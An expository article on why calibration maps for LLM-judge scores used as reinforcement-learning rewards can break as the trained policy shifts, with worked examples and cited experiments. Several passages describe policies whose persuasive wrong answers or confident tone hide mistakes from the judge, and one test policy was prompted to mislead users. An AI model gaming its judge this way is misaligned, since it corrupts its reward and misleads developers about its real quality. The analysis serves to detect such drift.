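# Why calibration of LLM judge scores breaks under policy distribution shift

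## How judge scores are corrected before they are used as rewards

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another language model's answers. Developers use judges in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each of its answers a numerical reward and making highly rewarded answers more likely. Judges can grade work that has no answer key, such as summaries and advice, and they cost far less than human raters. But some judges are stricter or more lenient than people, and many bunch their scores in a narrow part of the scale. Training pipelines therefore often apply a correction, which is any function that changes the raw score before it becomes a reward.

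Developers usually fit the correction once, before training starts, on answers from the initial model or from other models. Training then changes the model's answers, so the correction may no longer suit them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### The path of one answer

The model in training, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and the training program draws an answer from that distribution. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and some grading instructions, and outputs a grade, such as 4 out of 5. The correction converts this grade into the reward. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, often the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt, to get the answer's advantage. The algorithm makes the answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

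After many such steps, the policy writes different summaries for the same prompts than the base policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning. This change in outputs is called policy distribution shift.

A judge's score should predict a reference label, which may be a human rating, an answer key or the verdict of a stronger judge. A score is calibrated when it matches the average reference label of the answers that receive it. For right-or-wrong tasks, this means that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*). Some corrections are not meant to calibrate scores, and two of the common ones use no reference labels.

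### Probability weighting

Before a judge outputs a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible grade. Ordinary scoring keeps the most probable grade and throws the rest away. Probability weighting takes the average instead:

score = sum over all grades of (grade × probability of that grade)

If the judge gives grade 3 a probability of 0.2, grade 4 a probability of 0.5 and grade 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. A weaker summary might get probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which average to 3.7. Ordinary scoring gives both summaries a 4, the most likely grade. *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that answers with the same most likely grade can have different averages. The average also loses information, because a judge certain of grade 4 and a judge split evenly between grades 3 and 5 both produce 4.0.

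*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used this average directly as a reward, after rescaling it from the judge's 1-to-10 scale to between −1 and 1. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring with the whole distribution usually worked better than taking a single grade. The gain depends on how the judge works. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that when a judge writes out its reasoning first, its grade distribution often becomes sharper, so the average and the most probable grade nearly coincide.

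Reasoning also complicates the judge's grade probabilities. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to obtain them. One is to read the probabilities of the grade tokens directly. This is exact and takes little compute, but the judge must grade without reasoning, because once it has written out a line of reasoning, the probabilities reflect that particular line. The other is to sample several complete judgments and count how often each grade appears, which takes more compute.

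Probability weighting has no parameters to fit and needs no labels, so nothing ensures that the 4.1 matches the score a human rater would have given.

### Normalization by a stored mean and standard deviation

Normalization puts scores on a standard scale. Developers collect scores on a fixed set of answers, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and store both:

reward = (score − μ) / σ

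Subtracting the stored mean of 3.5 from the score of 4.1 and dividing by the stored standard deviation of 0.8 gives 0.75. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source code for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, applies this step with statistics from a calibration dataset. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts from the initial policy, computing the mean and standard deviation of the 5,000 rewards, and using those two numbers throughout training. Both papers normalize the output of reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge.

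The stored mean and standard deviation describe the answers developers used to compute them. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so these values change as the policy changes. Neither method uses reference labels, so a normalized reward of 0.75 means only that the judge scored the answer three quarters of a standard deviation above average, and an average answer may be good or bad.

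### Rescaling to human ratings

Rescaling does use reference labels. Developers take a set of answers, often called anchors, that have both a judge score and a human rating, and fit a function from one to the other. The simplest such function matches the mean and the standard deviation:

corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (score − judge mean)

If the human ratings have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the judge's scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, as before, the score of 4.1 becomes 3.75. This correction is affine, which means it multiplies the score by a positive constant and adds a second constant.

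Platt scaling suits judges that output a probability p that an answer is correct. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), applies a multiplier a and a shift b, and converts back:

corrected probability = sigmoid(a × log-odds(p) + b)

With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a judge score of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two parameters by maximum likelihood on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, written by four models other than the policy, and then kept them fixed. They used the answer key as the reference label. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) gives a variant for ratings on a scale, which first maps the human ratings to the range from 0 to 1.

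Isotonic regression picks the function with the smallest squared error on the anchors among all functions that never decrease as the judge score rises. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve. Suppose answers with judge scores of 3, 4 and 5 have average human ratings of 2.8, 3.6 and 3.4, with equally many answers at each score. The fall from 3.6 to 3.4 breaks the required order, so the algorithm pools the answers scored 4 and 5 and assigns them all 3.5, which ties answers that the judge had scored differently.

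Isotonic regression preserves the mean human rating of the anchors exactly, and Landesberg and Narayan (2025) rely on this property in *Causal Judge Evaluation* to estimate average quality. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), isotonic models fitted on expert-panel scores removed the average offset of three strict judges, but also compressed the range of scores because they raised them while the maximum stayed at 5. Li (2026) found in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that isotonic regression overfits when the input scores take only a few distinct values, and that Platt scaling is the more robust default.

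Quantile matching gives each judge score the human rating that holds the same rank:

corrected score = H⁻¹(J(score))

Here J(score) is the share of judge scores at or below that score, and H⁻¹ returns the human rating that has the same share of human ratings at or below it. If 70% of judge scores are 4 or lower and 70% of human ratings are 3 or lower, a judge score of 4 becomes a 3.

All four rescaling methods are monotone, so they may change the spacing between scores but never reverse their order. Platt scaling and isotonic regression require each anchor's judge score to be paired with its human rating. Mean-and-standard-deviation matching and quantile matching use only the anchors' judge scores and human ratings as two separate sets, so shuffling the human ratings would not change the result.

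### Matching the distribution versus predicting each answer

Because quantile matching ignores which answer gets which score, it can match the human distribution perfectly while leaving every answer with the wrong score. For example, human raters might score four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, while a judge scores them 5, 4, 2 and 1. The two sets of numbers are identical, so quantile matching changes nothing, and the average error remains 3 points. Giving all four answers a 3 would reproduce the human mean and halve the average error, but it would match the distribution very badly.

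In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) likewise uses a constant corrector to argue that no single number can establish how good a correction is. Morandi also warns that quantile matching may turn a low judge score into a high corrected one. That can happen across the whole scale, but the map cannot put a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one, so any wrong rankings were already present in the judge's scores.

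Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, asked four models to rate the success of 1,636 recorded spoken conversations between strangers, whose own survey answers served as the reference. The models used the scale differently, so the researchers fitted affine corrections on small anchor sets. They recommended matching the mean and standard deviation on 32 conversations. They measured fit by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into another. With 32 well-chosen anchors, the distance to the human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.48. The rank correlation with human scores, 0.32 for the best judge, did not change because an affine correction cannot reorder the scores.

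The researchers then applied the same corrections to 200 telephone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. The average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success dropped from 1.44 to 0.29, but this measures how well the judges agreed with each other, not with people. When the judges had to pick the conversation that human raters preferred, only three of 18 results were reliably better than chance. On task success, the best judge chose correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a rule that always picks the shorter conversation and 84.2% for human raters.

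Isotonic regression uses paired scores and ratings, but it cannot add information that the judge lacks. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 judge configurations against workers' ratings of AI output on a nine-point scale. Isotonic regression cut the average bias to at most 0.003 points for every configuration with near-complete data, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Some of the unexplained variance is probably disagreement between workers, since each answer had only one rater. A constant fitted without any judge estimated the share of answers that workers found acceptable about as well as a correction aimed directly at that share.

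A correction can also make scores more accurate on individual answers while moving their distribution further from the human one. Across the five datasets of Subasic and colleagues, isotonic regression reduced the typical error per answer by 26% but left the distribution of scores about 9% further from the human distribution than the raw scores were. This is expected because isotonic regression predicts an average rating, and averages are less extreme than the ratings behind them. Quantile matching did better on both measures in that comparison, so matching the distribution well does not have to reduce accuracy. For training, accuracy on individual answers matters more, since the policy learns from the differences between answers.

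### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

For right-or-wrong tasks, the usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins of similar scores, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average score − share correct|

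Suppose a judge scores 60 answers at 0.9, of which 75% are correct, and 40 answers at 0.3, of which 30% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

If we replaced the judge with a rule that scores every answer 0.57, because 57 of the 100 are correct, all answers would fall into one bin. The gap in that bin would be zero, so the ECE would be zero too. The rule would be perfectly calibrated, but a policy would learn nothing from it as a reward because good and bad answers get the same score.

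The Brier score reveals this problem. It is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The constant rule gets 0.245 and the imperfect judge gets 0.21. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but, for this reason, do not use it to decide their comparisons.

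### From reward to policy update

The rule that connects rewards to learning is the policy gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state it in one line:

gradient of expected reward = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to change the model's parameters to make the answer more probable. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on the answer. Subtracting it from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

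Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. With m for the mean reward of the group and s for its standard deviation, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − m

Four summaries with rewards of 4.1, 3.7, 3.2 and 3.0 have a mean of 3.5. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives about 1.40, 0.46, −0.70 and −1.16. If all four summaries had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens however many of the answers were wrong. This loss of gradient is the danger in score saturation, when nearly all answers get the top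 score.

Most recipes also restrain the policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the objective for training with a language model as the source of rewards:

maximize E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy π₀ is a frozen reference, usually the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from the current policy π. An answer that is twice as probable under π as under π₀ contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy's answers closer to those of π₀.

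### What a fixed correction assumes

Morandi names two assumptions behind any correction of this kind. The first is that the anchors come from the same distribution as the answers the correction will later handle. The second is that neither the judge nor the human raters change in the meantime. A frozen judge with a stable reference label satisfies the second assumption. Reinforcement learning puts the first at risk because its purpose is to change the answers.

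It is an open question whether a fixed correction stays calibrated on answers from a policy it was not fitted on. If it does not, the harm might still be small, because the advantage depends on score differences within a group, and any constant that the correction adds to every score cancels out. Where the miscalibration does change the update, developers might refresh the correction with new labels during training, much as the quantile matching of Subasic and colleagues updates after each labelled answer.

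## The view that a fixed correction stops being valid as the policy changes

A rescaling map estimates an average. For each judge score, it gives the mean reference label of the anchors with that score. For answers drawn from a policy π, the quantity behind the estimate is

f_π(s) = E[reference label | judge score = s]

The argument against a fixed correction is that the average label at a given score depends on the policy, as the subscript π indicates. Many different answers get the same score, and some are better than others, so their average label depends on how often the policy writes each one. Training changes those frequencies, so the average can move even if the judge is frozen, the raters are consistent and the prompts stay the same.

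A fixed correction would stay valid if every answer with a given score had the same expected label, because then it would not matter which of those answers the policy wrote. Real judges seem far from meeting this condition, as the large unexplained variance in Lyu and Thompson's study suggests. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) accordingly treats calibration as a property of a judge on a particular distribution, not of the judge alone.

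### One judge and two changed policies

Consider a judge that accepts or rejects answers to right-or-wrong questions. Its sensitivity is 0.9, meaning that it accepts 90% of correct answers, and its specificity is 0.7, meaning that it rejects 70% of wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with these error rates to show how far the share of accepted answers can lie from true accuracy:

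acceptance rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the base policy answers correctly half the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong ones, and rejects 5 correct and 35 wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 45/60 = 0.75 probability of being correct, and a rejected one has a 5/40 = 0.125 probability. A calibration map fitted on these answers assigns those two values, and their average over all 100 answers is 0.50, which is the true accuracy.

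The policy now changes while the map stays fixed. In Case A, the policy's accuracy rises to 0.8 and the judge's error rates stay the same. In Case B, the policy's accuracy stays at 0.5, but its wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge's specificity falls to 0.2.

| | Base policy | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
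| Share correct among accepted answers | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Share correct among rejected answers | 0.125 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mean score after the fixed correction | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The fixed map is 0.19 too low in Case A and 0.16 too high in Case B. The errors have opposite signs because the map's mean output depends only on the acceptance rate. That output is 0.125 + 0.625 × acceptance rate, so each additional accepted answer adds 0.625 to the estimated number of correct answers. This is too little in Case A, where accuracy rises by 0.30 while the acceptance rate rises by only 0.18, and too much in Case B, where the acceptance rate rises by 0.25 but accuracy does not rise. A team tracking the corrected mean during training would conclude that the policy improved more in Case B than in Case A.

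Landesberg and Narayan deliberately produced the error in Case A, using 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences as the reference. About 51% of the test pairs had a positive label. The map's estimate of the test mean was 0.14 too low when 30% of the anchors were positive and 0.14 too high when 70% were. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates to estimate accuracy from the acceptance rate, had an average error below 0.007.

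That correction requires the judge's error rates to stay stable, but they can differ from one model's answers to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, and the judges saw each model's reasoning without the final letter. On engineering questions, the judge Mistral Large rejected 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 63.7% of Gemma's, a milder form of Case B. On biology questions, it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma's.

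The biology figures and the two models' accuracies imply that about 7% of the Qwen answers the judge rejected were correct, compared with about 70% of the Gemma answers it rejected. A map fitted on Qwen's answers would estimate Gemma's accuracy at about 0.60, when it was 0.77. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate by raw acceptance rate and 33 points less accurate after a Rogan-Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates.

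Biology was the worst of the four subjects Fiedler examined. In the other three, the difference in overall judge quality between the two models was within sampling error. Gemma and Qwen are unrelated models, whereas a trained policy starts from its base policy, so a judge's error rates might differ less between a policy and its base. On the other hand, nobody had trained Gemma or Qwen to score well with these judges, and such training might make the error rates differ more.

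### Why scores alone cannot repair the map

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 0.60 to 0.78. Case A, with accuracy at 0.8, would produce that rate, but so would an accuracy of 0.5 with specificity reduced to 0.34. The map gives a mean of 0.61 in both cases, and the team could not determine which policy it has from any amount of unlabelled data.

Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this. If every new answer gets the same score, the unlabelled data are identical whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. Any procedure must therefore give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

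An added assumption can decide between the cases, but it may be wrong. One method assumes that only accuracy has changed, as in Case A, and estimates the new accuracy from unlabelled scores. It reduced the error when Afrin and Shihab simulated a change in accuracy alone. When they moved corrections between real tasks, the corrected scores were worse than the uncorrected ones in 49% of transfers.

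Those transfers covered 448 combinations of a judge, an old task and a new task, with eight small judges scoring answers to eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarization and code. Platt scaling fitted on the old task gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores in 34% of transfers, and isotonic regression did so in 33%. Temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling without the shift b, worsened the Brier score in 13% of transfers when fitted on the old task and in 9% when fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new one. Leaving out b probably helped because b partly encodes how often the old answers were correct.

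Platt scaling still improved the average Brier score for these judges, whose raw probabilities were poor. For four stronger judges with better raw probabilities, it made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. A correction fitted on other data can do more damage when the raw scores are already good. These results show that a correction can make scores less accurate, but they are only indirect evidence about policy change, because the prompts changed along with the answers and each correction was fitted on only 24 labelled answers.

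### Scores outside the fitted range

Cases A and B concern scores that the base policy's answers also received. Reinforcement learning pushes scores upward, so the trained policy's answers may receive scores that few or no anchors had. The map then has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the map's shape.

Suppose the highest anchor score is 0.80 and the map gives 0.71 there, as in the earlier example of Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.5. Isotonic regression has no data above that point, so it assigns its last value, 0.71, to scores of 0.95 and 0.99. Platt scaling follows its curve and gives 0.92 and 0.98.

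The isotonic map gives every answer with a judge score above 0.80 the same reward, so the policy gains nothing from improving further. With Platt scaling the reward keeps rising, but the values come from the sigmoid rather than from labelled answers. If wrong answers from the policy reached a judge score of 0.99, Platt scaling would give them a reward of 0.98, and the isotonic map would give them 0.71.

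*Causal Judge Evaluation* includes a check for this problem. If more than 5% of a new policy's scores fall outside the range of the anchors and the calibration map is flat at that end, the paper recommends reporting only how policies rank, not how good they are.

### Stored constants and averaged grades

Corrections that don't use reference labels can also go out of date. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10, and the base policy's answers have a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Normalizing with these constants gives rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Later in training, the scores have a mean of 8.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the same constants give rewards with a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

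An answer scored 9.0 gets a reward of 2.00, and one scored 8.2 gets 1.47. Up-to-date constants would give them 1 and −1. The higher mean does no harm, because the baseline removes it. The smaller spread matters if the algorithm does not divide by the group's own standard deviation. Reward differences are 3.75 times smaller than with up-to-date constants, but the KL coefficient β has stayed the same, so the KL penalty counts for 3.75 times as much relative to them. That may keep the policy closer to the base policy than the developers intended. However, updating the constants would magnify differences that may be mostly noise.

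Probability weighting uses no stored constants, but its averages cannot exceed the top grade of 5. The two summaries in the earlier example averaged 4.1 and 3.7. After training, the judge might give grade 5 a probability of 0.99 for one summary and 0.97 for another, with the remainder on grade 4. Their averages would be 4.99 and 4.97, a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.4. A rescaling map would have to separate these averages in a region where the base policy supplied hardly any anchors.

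### A test for each new policy

With some labels from the new policy, a team can check whether an old map still works. *Causal Judge Evaluation* is built around such a check. Let Y be an answer's reference label, S its judge score and f the fitted map. The residual Y − f(S) is the amount by which the map undervalues the answer. For a new policy π′,

E_π′[Y] − E_π′[f(S)] = E_π′[Y − f(S)]

The left side is the error in the policy's estimated average quality, and the right side is its mean residual. The map therefore gives the correct average for π′ exactly when the mean residual is zero. The mean residual is +0.19 in Case A and −0.16 in Case B. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new policy to test whether its mean residual is zero. If the policy fails the test, the team should refit the map or stop making claims about absolute quality.

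Proponents of this view distinguish this failure from the more familiar problem of changed prompts. A new policy can answer the same prompts in a different style, and the judge may be biased toward that style. A team that keeps its training prompts fixed has therefore ruled out only one of the two ways the anchors can become unrepresentative.

A small or zero mean residual proves little about whether the map is right for individual answers, because errors can cancel. Suppose the example policy reaches an accuracy of 0.6 while specificity falls to 0.45. The acceptance rate is then 0.76, and the fixed map gives a mean of exactly 0.60. But both of the map's values are wrong, since accepted answers are correct 71% of the time, not 75%, and rejected ones 25% of the time, not 12.5%. Afrin and Shihab show that the calibration error is always at least as large as the absolute mean residual, so a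 large residual does prove that the map has failed. In Case B, for example, the calibration error is 0.22 and the residual is 0.16.

Landesberg and Narayan ran the test on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels under the same grading instructions. Both graded from 0 to 100, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. Five policies answered every prompt:

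- the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model;
- a clone, with the same model and system prompt but a different random seed;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with a system prompt that told it to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that would most improve the user's life;
- the base model with a system prompt that told it to confuse and mislead the user.

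The researchers fitted the map on the base policy's answers and tested it on the other four policies, with labels for a quarter of the answers. The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universe policy passed, with residuals centered on zero. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the map overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale on average, though it still ranked this policy last.

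The three passes count against a strong version of the view, because the map's average stayed accurate even for a model almost six times larger than the base. But the policies that passed all had an average quality near 0.75, so the mix of good and bad answers had barely changed. The failure also doesn't prove that the judge made new kinds of error on misleading answers. In the earlier example, the fixed map would give a policy with an accuracy of 0.1 a mean of 0.35 even with the judge's error rates unchanged, which is the reverse of Case A.

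A second experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* also supports this view. Five policies wrote solutions to 257 programming problems, with unit tests as the reference and GPT-4o mini as the judge. A map from judge scores to test results, fitted on GPT-4o's solutions, passed for two other prompts to the same model. It failed for GPT-4o mini (mean residual −0.065) and for a deliberately buggy policy (−0.280). The researchers attribute the first failure to a model judging its own work, and the second to low scores that were rare among the anchors.

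The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the map gave nearly every solution the base policy's average. GPT-4o passed the tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 80.9%, and the difference of 6.5 points equals the residual. For the buggy policy, the difference was 31.4 points, close to the residual of 28.0. A map fitted to an uninformative judge gives every solution the base average, and the judge's reported sensitivity and specificity for code added up to only 1.05, where 1 means no information. When the judge is weaker, a fixed map's estimates stay closer to the base policy's average, however the new policy performs.

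### Why old answers are a poor substitute for new ones

In principle, labelled answers from the base policy could be enough. Training changes how often the policy gives each answer to a prompt, but it does not change whether that answer is correct. A team could therefore weight each base answer by how much more often the new policy writes it:

w = π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Each old answer is weighted by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy, so an answer that is three times as likely counts three times. Afrin and Shihab prove that, with exact weights, a map that minimizes the weighted error on the old answers also minimizes the error on the new ones. This requires the base policy to have some chance of writing every answer that the new policy might write. In practice, it must also write such answers often enough for them to appear in the sample.

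Landesberg and Narayan used these weights to estimate each policy's average quality from the base policy's answers alone. The usual check on such weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is small when a few answers carry nearly all the weight. For the three policies that really differed from the base, it was below 1% of the full sample. Smoothing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the resulting estimates ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Generating new answers from each policy and correcting their judge scores gave the right order 94% of the time.

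Part of the problem was that the computed answer probabilities were unreliable. The clone was the same policy as the base, so all its weights should have been 1, but its effective sample size before smoothing was only 26%. The more basic problem was that the base answers poorly covered the kinds of answers the other three policies gave. Smoothing makes the weights more even but cannot supply missing answers. For each new policy, the researchers marked out a region containing the 90% of its own answers to which it assigned the highest probability per token. About 80% of base answers fell in that region for the clone, but only 19% to 49% did for the other three policies.

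They also derive a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate of this kind:

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

Here α and β are the shares of the new and the old policy's answers that fall in the region, n is the number of old answers, and σ is the smallest noise in the labels there. χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their answers within the region. The limit rises as β shrinks, however well the team handles the weights. Long answers make this worse because small differences at each token multiply. In simulations with exact weights and medium or large policy changes, β fell from above 0.8 for 25-token answers to below 0.01 for 400-token answers.

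These experiments estimated averages and did not refit a calibration map, but a weighted refit would depend on the same base answers. Off-policy corrected reward modeling applies such weights to reward models during training, and it also depends on overlap between the base policy's answers and the current policy's. When a policy has moved far from its base, the practical remedy is to label some of its own answers.

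### The missing ingredient is training against the judge

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested existing models with different sizes and instructions, none of which came from reinforcement learning against the judge. The answers of the three successful policies had not been selected for high judge scores, so their results do not show that a map would stay valid under such selection. The unhelpful policy's failure shows that a map can break while the prompts stay the same. But that policy was instructed to mislead, whereas reinforcement learning favors whatever the judge scores highly, so its failure does not show that training will break a map.

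Selection by score is not harmful in itself. With the KL-penalized objective, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r / β)

where β is again the penalty coefficient. If the reward r depends only on the judge's score, two answers to the same prompt with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. The mix of answers at that score does not change, and neither does their average label. For a single prompt, the example judge would accept more answers than before, and 75% of the accepted ones would still be correct. A map fitted across many prompts could drift even so, because the prompts behind each score would change in proportion.

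Real training does more than reweight old answers, because an update that makes one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, including some that the base policy almost never wrote. If the policy learns to solve more problems, the fixed map undervalues it, as in Case A. If it instead learns a confident tone that hides mistakes from the judge, the map overvalues it, as in Case B. Both can happen in the same run, and only labelled answers from the policy during training can show which effect is larger.

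## The view that a well-chosen correction can stay valid

A fitted map fails when the average label at a given score changes, but a correction does not have to rely on that average. It can use the judge's error rates, which may hold steady while the policy improves, to estimate the policy's true accuracy. It can also compare each answer with the base policy, which never changes. This comparison produces a reward for each answer, but the reward does not measure whether the answer is true.

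### Estimating accuracy from error rates

Collecting the terms in the earlier formula for the acceptance rate shows that it rises in a straight line with accuracy:

acceptance rate = accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

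accuracy = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, in which case the formula divides by zero. Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity once, on labelled anchors. After that they need only the acceptance rate on new answers, which requires no labels.

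The estimator can outlast a calibration map because sensitivity is a rate among correct answers only. Making correct answers more common does not change it. A calibration map starts from the verdict instead, and Bayes' rule ties its values to accuracy:

P(correct | accepted) = accuracy × sensitivity / acceptance rate

Lee and colleagues build their proof on this difference. They assume that the judge accepts correct answers at the same rate in the anchors and the new answers, and wrong answers at the same rate in both, but they let accuracy differ between the two sets. The expected value of the estimate then equals the true accuracy if the judge's error rates are known. Estimating those rates from anchors adds a bias that shrinks as the number of anchors grows.

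They also ran simulations with the example judge's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. Half of the new answers were always correct, while the share of correct answers among the 200 anchors ranged from 25% to 75%. Over 10,000 repetitions, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed centered on the truth, and four alternatives did not. Working through the formulas gives the expected estimates at the two extremes, where the right answer is 0.50 in both columns:

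| Estimator | 25% of anchors correct | 75% of anchors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the anchors | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Acceptance rate plus the anchors' average gap between label and verdict | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fixed calibration map | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In Case A, where only the policy's accuracy changed, the estimator gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.80, which is exactly right, whereas the fixed map gave 0.61.

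The estimate is also noisy. With 100 correct and 100 wrong anchors, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08 around that 0.80, no matter how many new answers the judge scores. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found other estimators more precise for accept-or-reject judges, but those need labeled answers from the model under evaluation.

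The noise a correction adds can outweigh its benefit. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate, using 10% of the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected ones did in 37% of random splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates matched the human ranking in 86% of splits, and the correction reduced that to 46%.

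### When the error rates change too

In Case B, where the judge's specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.2, the estimator gives (0.85 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.92, but the true accuracy is 0.50. Both the raw acceptance rate of 0.85 and the fixed map's 0.66 are closer. The formula keeps the error rates at their old values, so it attributes the higher acceptance rate to better answers, even though the answers did not improve.

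The size of the error has a simple form. If specificity falls by d and sensitivity falls by e, then

estimate − accuracy = [(1 − accuracy) × d − accuracy × e] / J

where J is the value from the anchors. In Case B this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.42. At an accuracy of 0.8, the same fall in specificity would cause an error of only 0.17, because there are fewer wrong answers for the judge to miss. Dividing by J makes any mismatch worse when the judge is weak. Fiedler shows that this is not peculiar to Rogan-Gladen: prediction-powered inference, a rival method that normally uses labels from each model, turns into the same estimator when it has to reuse one model's labels for another.

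Fiedler's mathematics questions show that a team may get little warning that a shared correction will fail. Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate on these questions, with a true difference of +0.003 in Gemma's favor. The judge, Mistral Large, had a somewhat lower J on Gemma's answers, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so a team might reasonably have assumed equal error rates. The raw acceptance rates put Gemma 4.6 percentage points behind Qwen. Correcting both models with one set of error rates widened the gap to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

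Other work suggests that error rates move in a predictable direction. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged those answers without an answer key. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the judges' specificity fell substantially, while their sensitivity rose slightly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a fall in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 when stronger models wrote the answers, which almost exactly matches Case B. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in advanced mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Sonnet, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

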